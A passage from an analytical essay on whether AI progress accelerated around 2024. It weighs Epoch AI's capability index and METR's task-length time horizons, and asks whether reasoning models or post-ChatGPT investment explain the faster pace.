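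The 90 percent figure is uncertain. The best score changes only when a new model beats the record, so the trend line is based on few observations, and Epoch AI chose the date of the break by looking at the same data. The index's points also don't correspond to a fixed amount of improvement. If 8 points at the top of the scale represent less real improvement than 8 points lower down, some of the acceleration comes from the scale. And if the index relies heavily on mathematics and coding tests, it will exaggerate the effect of methods that help most with those.

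The index shows no second acceleration like the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because METR included unreleased models and studied only one company.

### METR's measure of task length

METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). This measure grows exponentially, so a jump would multiply it once, while faster progress would shorten its doubling time.

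METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for task length of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures suggest that growth has sped up, but a gradual speedup since 2019 could produce them without any break in 2024. Models in which better AI leads to faster research produce this kind of gradual speedup without any one advance being responsible.

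In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of a doubling, so it would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by a few days. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put it at 4.2 months for a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

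The measure now has few tasks hard enough to test the newest models. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. We therefore can't use the measure to tell whether the pace has changed since then.

### Reasoning models or money

Epoch AI dates the faster pace to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models, the obvious explanation, don't quite fit. The investment that followed ChatGPT fits at least as well, since a company that raised money in early 2023 might take a year or more to train a larger model with it. But the April 2024 date is estimated from so few models that it could easily be several months off.

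The two causes also strengthened each other. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute, so laboratories could not have pushed reasoning models as far without the money. Good results from reasoning models then helped attract more money. There may be no clear answer to what share of the acceleration each one caused, because either might have achieved much less without the other.

The answer matters for carry-over. Suppose reasoning models were coming anyway, arrived six months early, and affected only the pace. The formula for early research tools, in which the gain is the head start times 1 − 1/u, then gives very different results for the same graph, depending on the answer.

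| What raised the pace from 8 to 15 points a year | Pace without reasoning models | Carry-over | Later milestones come earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models alone | 8 points a year | 0.47 | 2.8 months |
| Half each | 11.5 points a year | 0.23 | 1.4 months |
| Spending alone | 15 points a year | 0 | 0 months |

Even the first row is an equal shift of less than three months, so a steeper line is weak evidence that the time gained from an early idea keeps growing.

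### What a cleaner test would need

The most useful data on reasoning models would come from inside the AI companies. If each company recorded when it began training reasoning models and how much compute it used each month, researchers could compare companies that had similar compute but started at different times. METR had some data of this kind from Anthropic. The comparison would still be difficult, because several companies released their first reasoning models within a few months of one another and could learn from each other.

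Comparing kinds of task would also help to show whether spending or reasoning models sped up progress. If spending was the cause, progress should have sped up on most tasks, whereas reasoning models should have sped it up mainly on tasks where working through the steps helps, such as mathematics, and much less on recalling facts. But extra money also pays for training data, and laboratories may have bought more of it for mathematics than for other subjects, so spending could also have sped up mathematics the most.

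Neither approach would show how far later milestones moved because an idea came early. Measuring that would require an advance whose timing was close to accidental, as it was for Celera's genes, and the dates of later milestones across the whole field, including areas that lost people to the new idea. Since there is only one AI field, the baseline would have to come from forecasts that people recorded before they knew about the advance. The difference between those forecasts and the actual dates would give an estimate of the time gained, but it would also reflect every other reason the forecasts were wrong.

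Averaging out those other reasons would take many advances. Suppose ideas typically arrive six months early and half of that head start carries over, so milestones come three months earlier. If the forecasts are typically wrong by a year for unrelated reasons, it would take about 64 independent advances to distinguish a three-month gain from no gain, or from the full six months. Williams had more than a thousand genes to compare. AI has had far fewer advances as prominent as reasoning models, and they came close enough together that their effects overlap.
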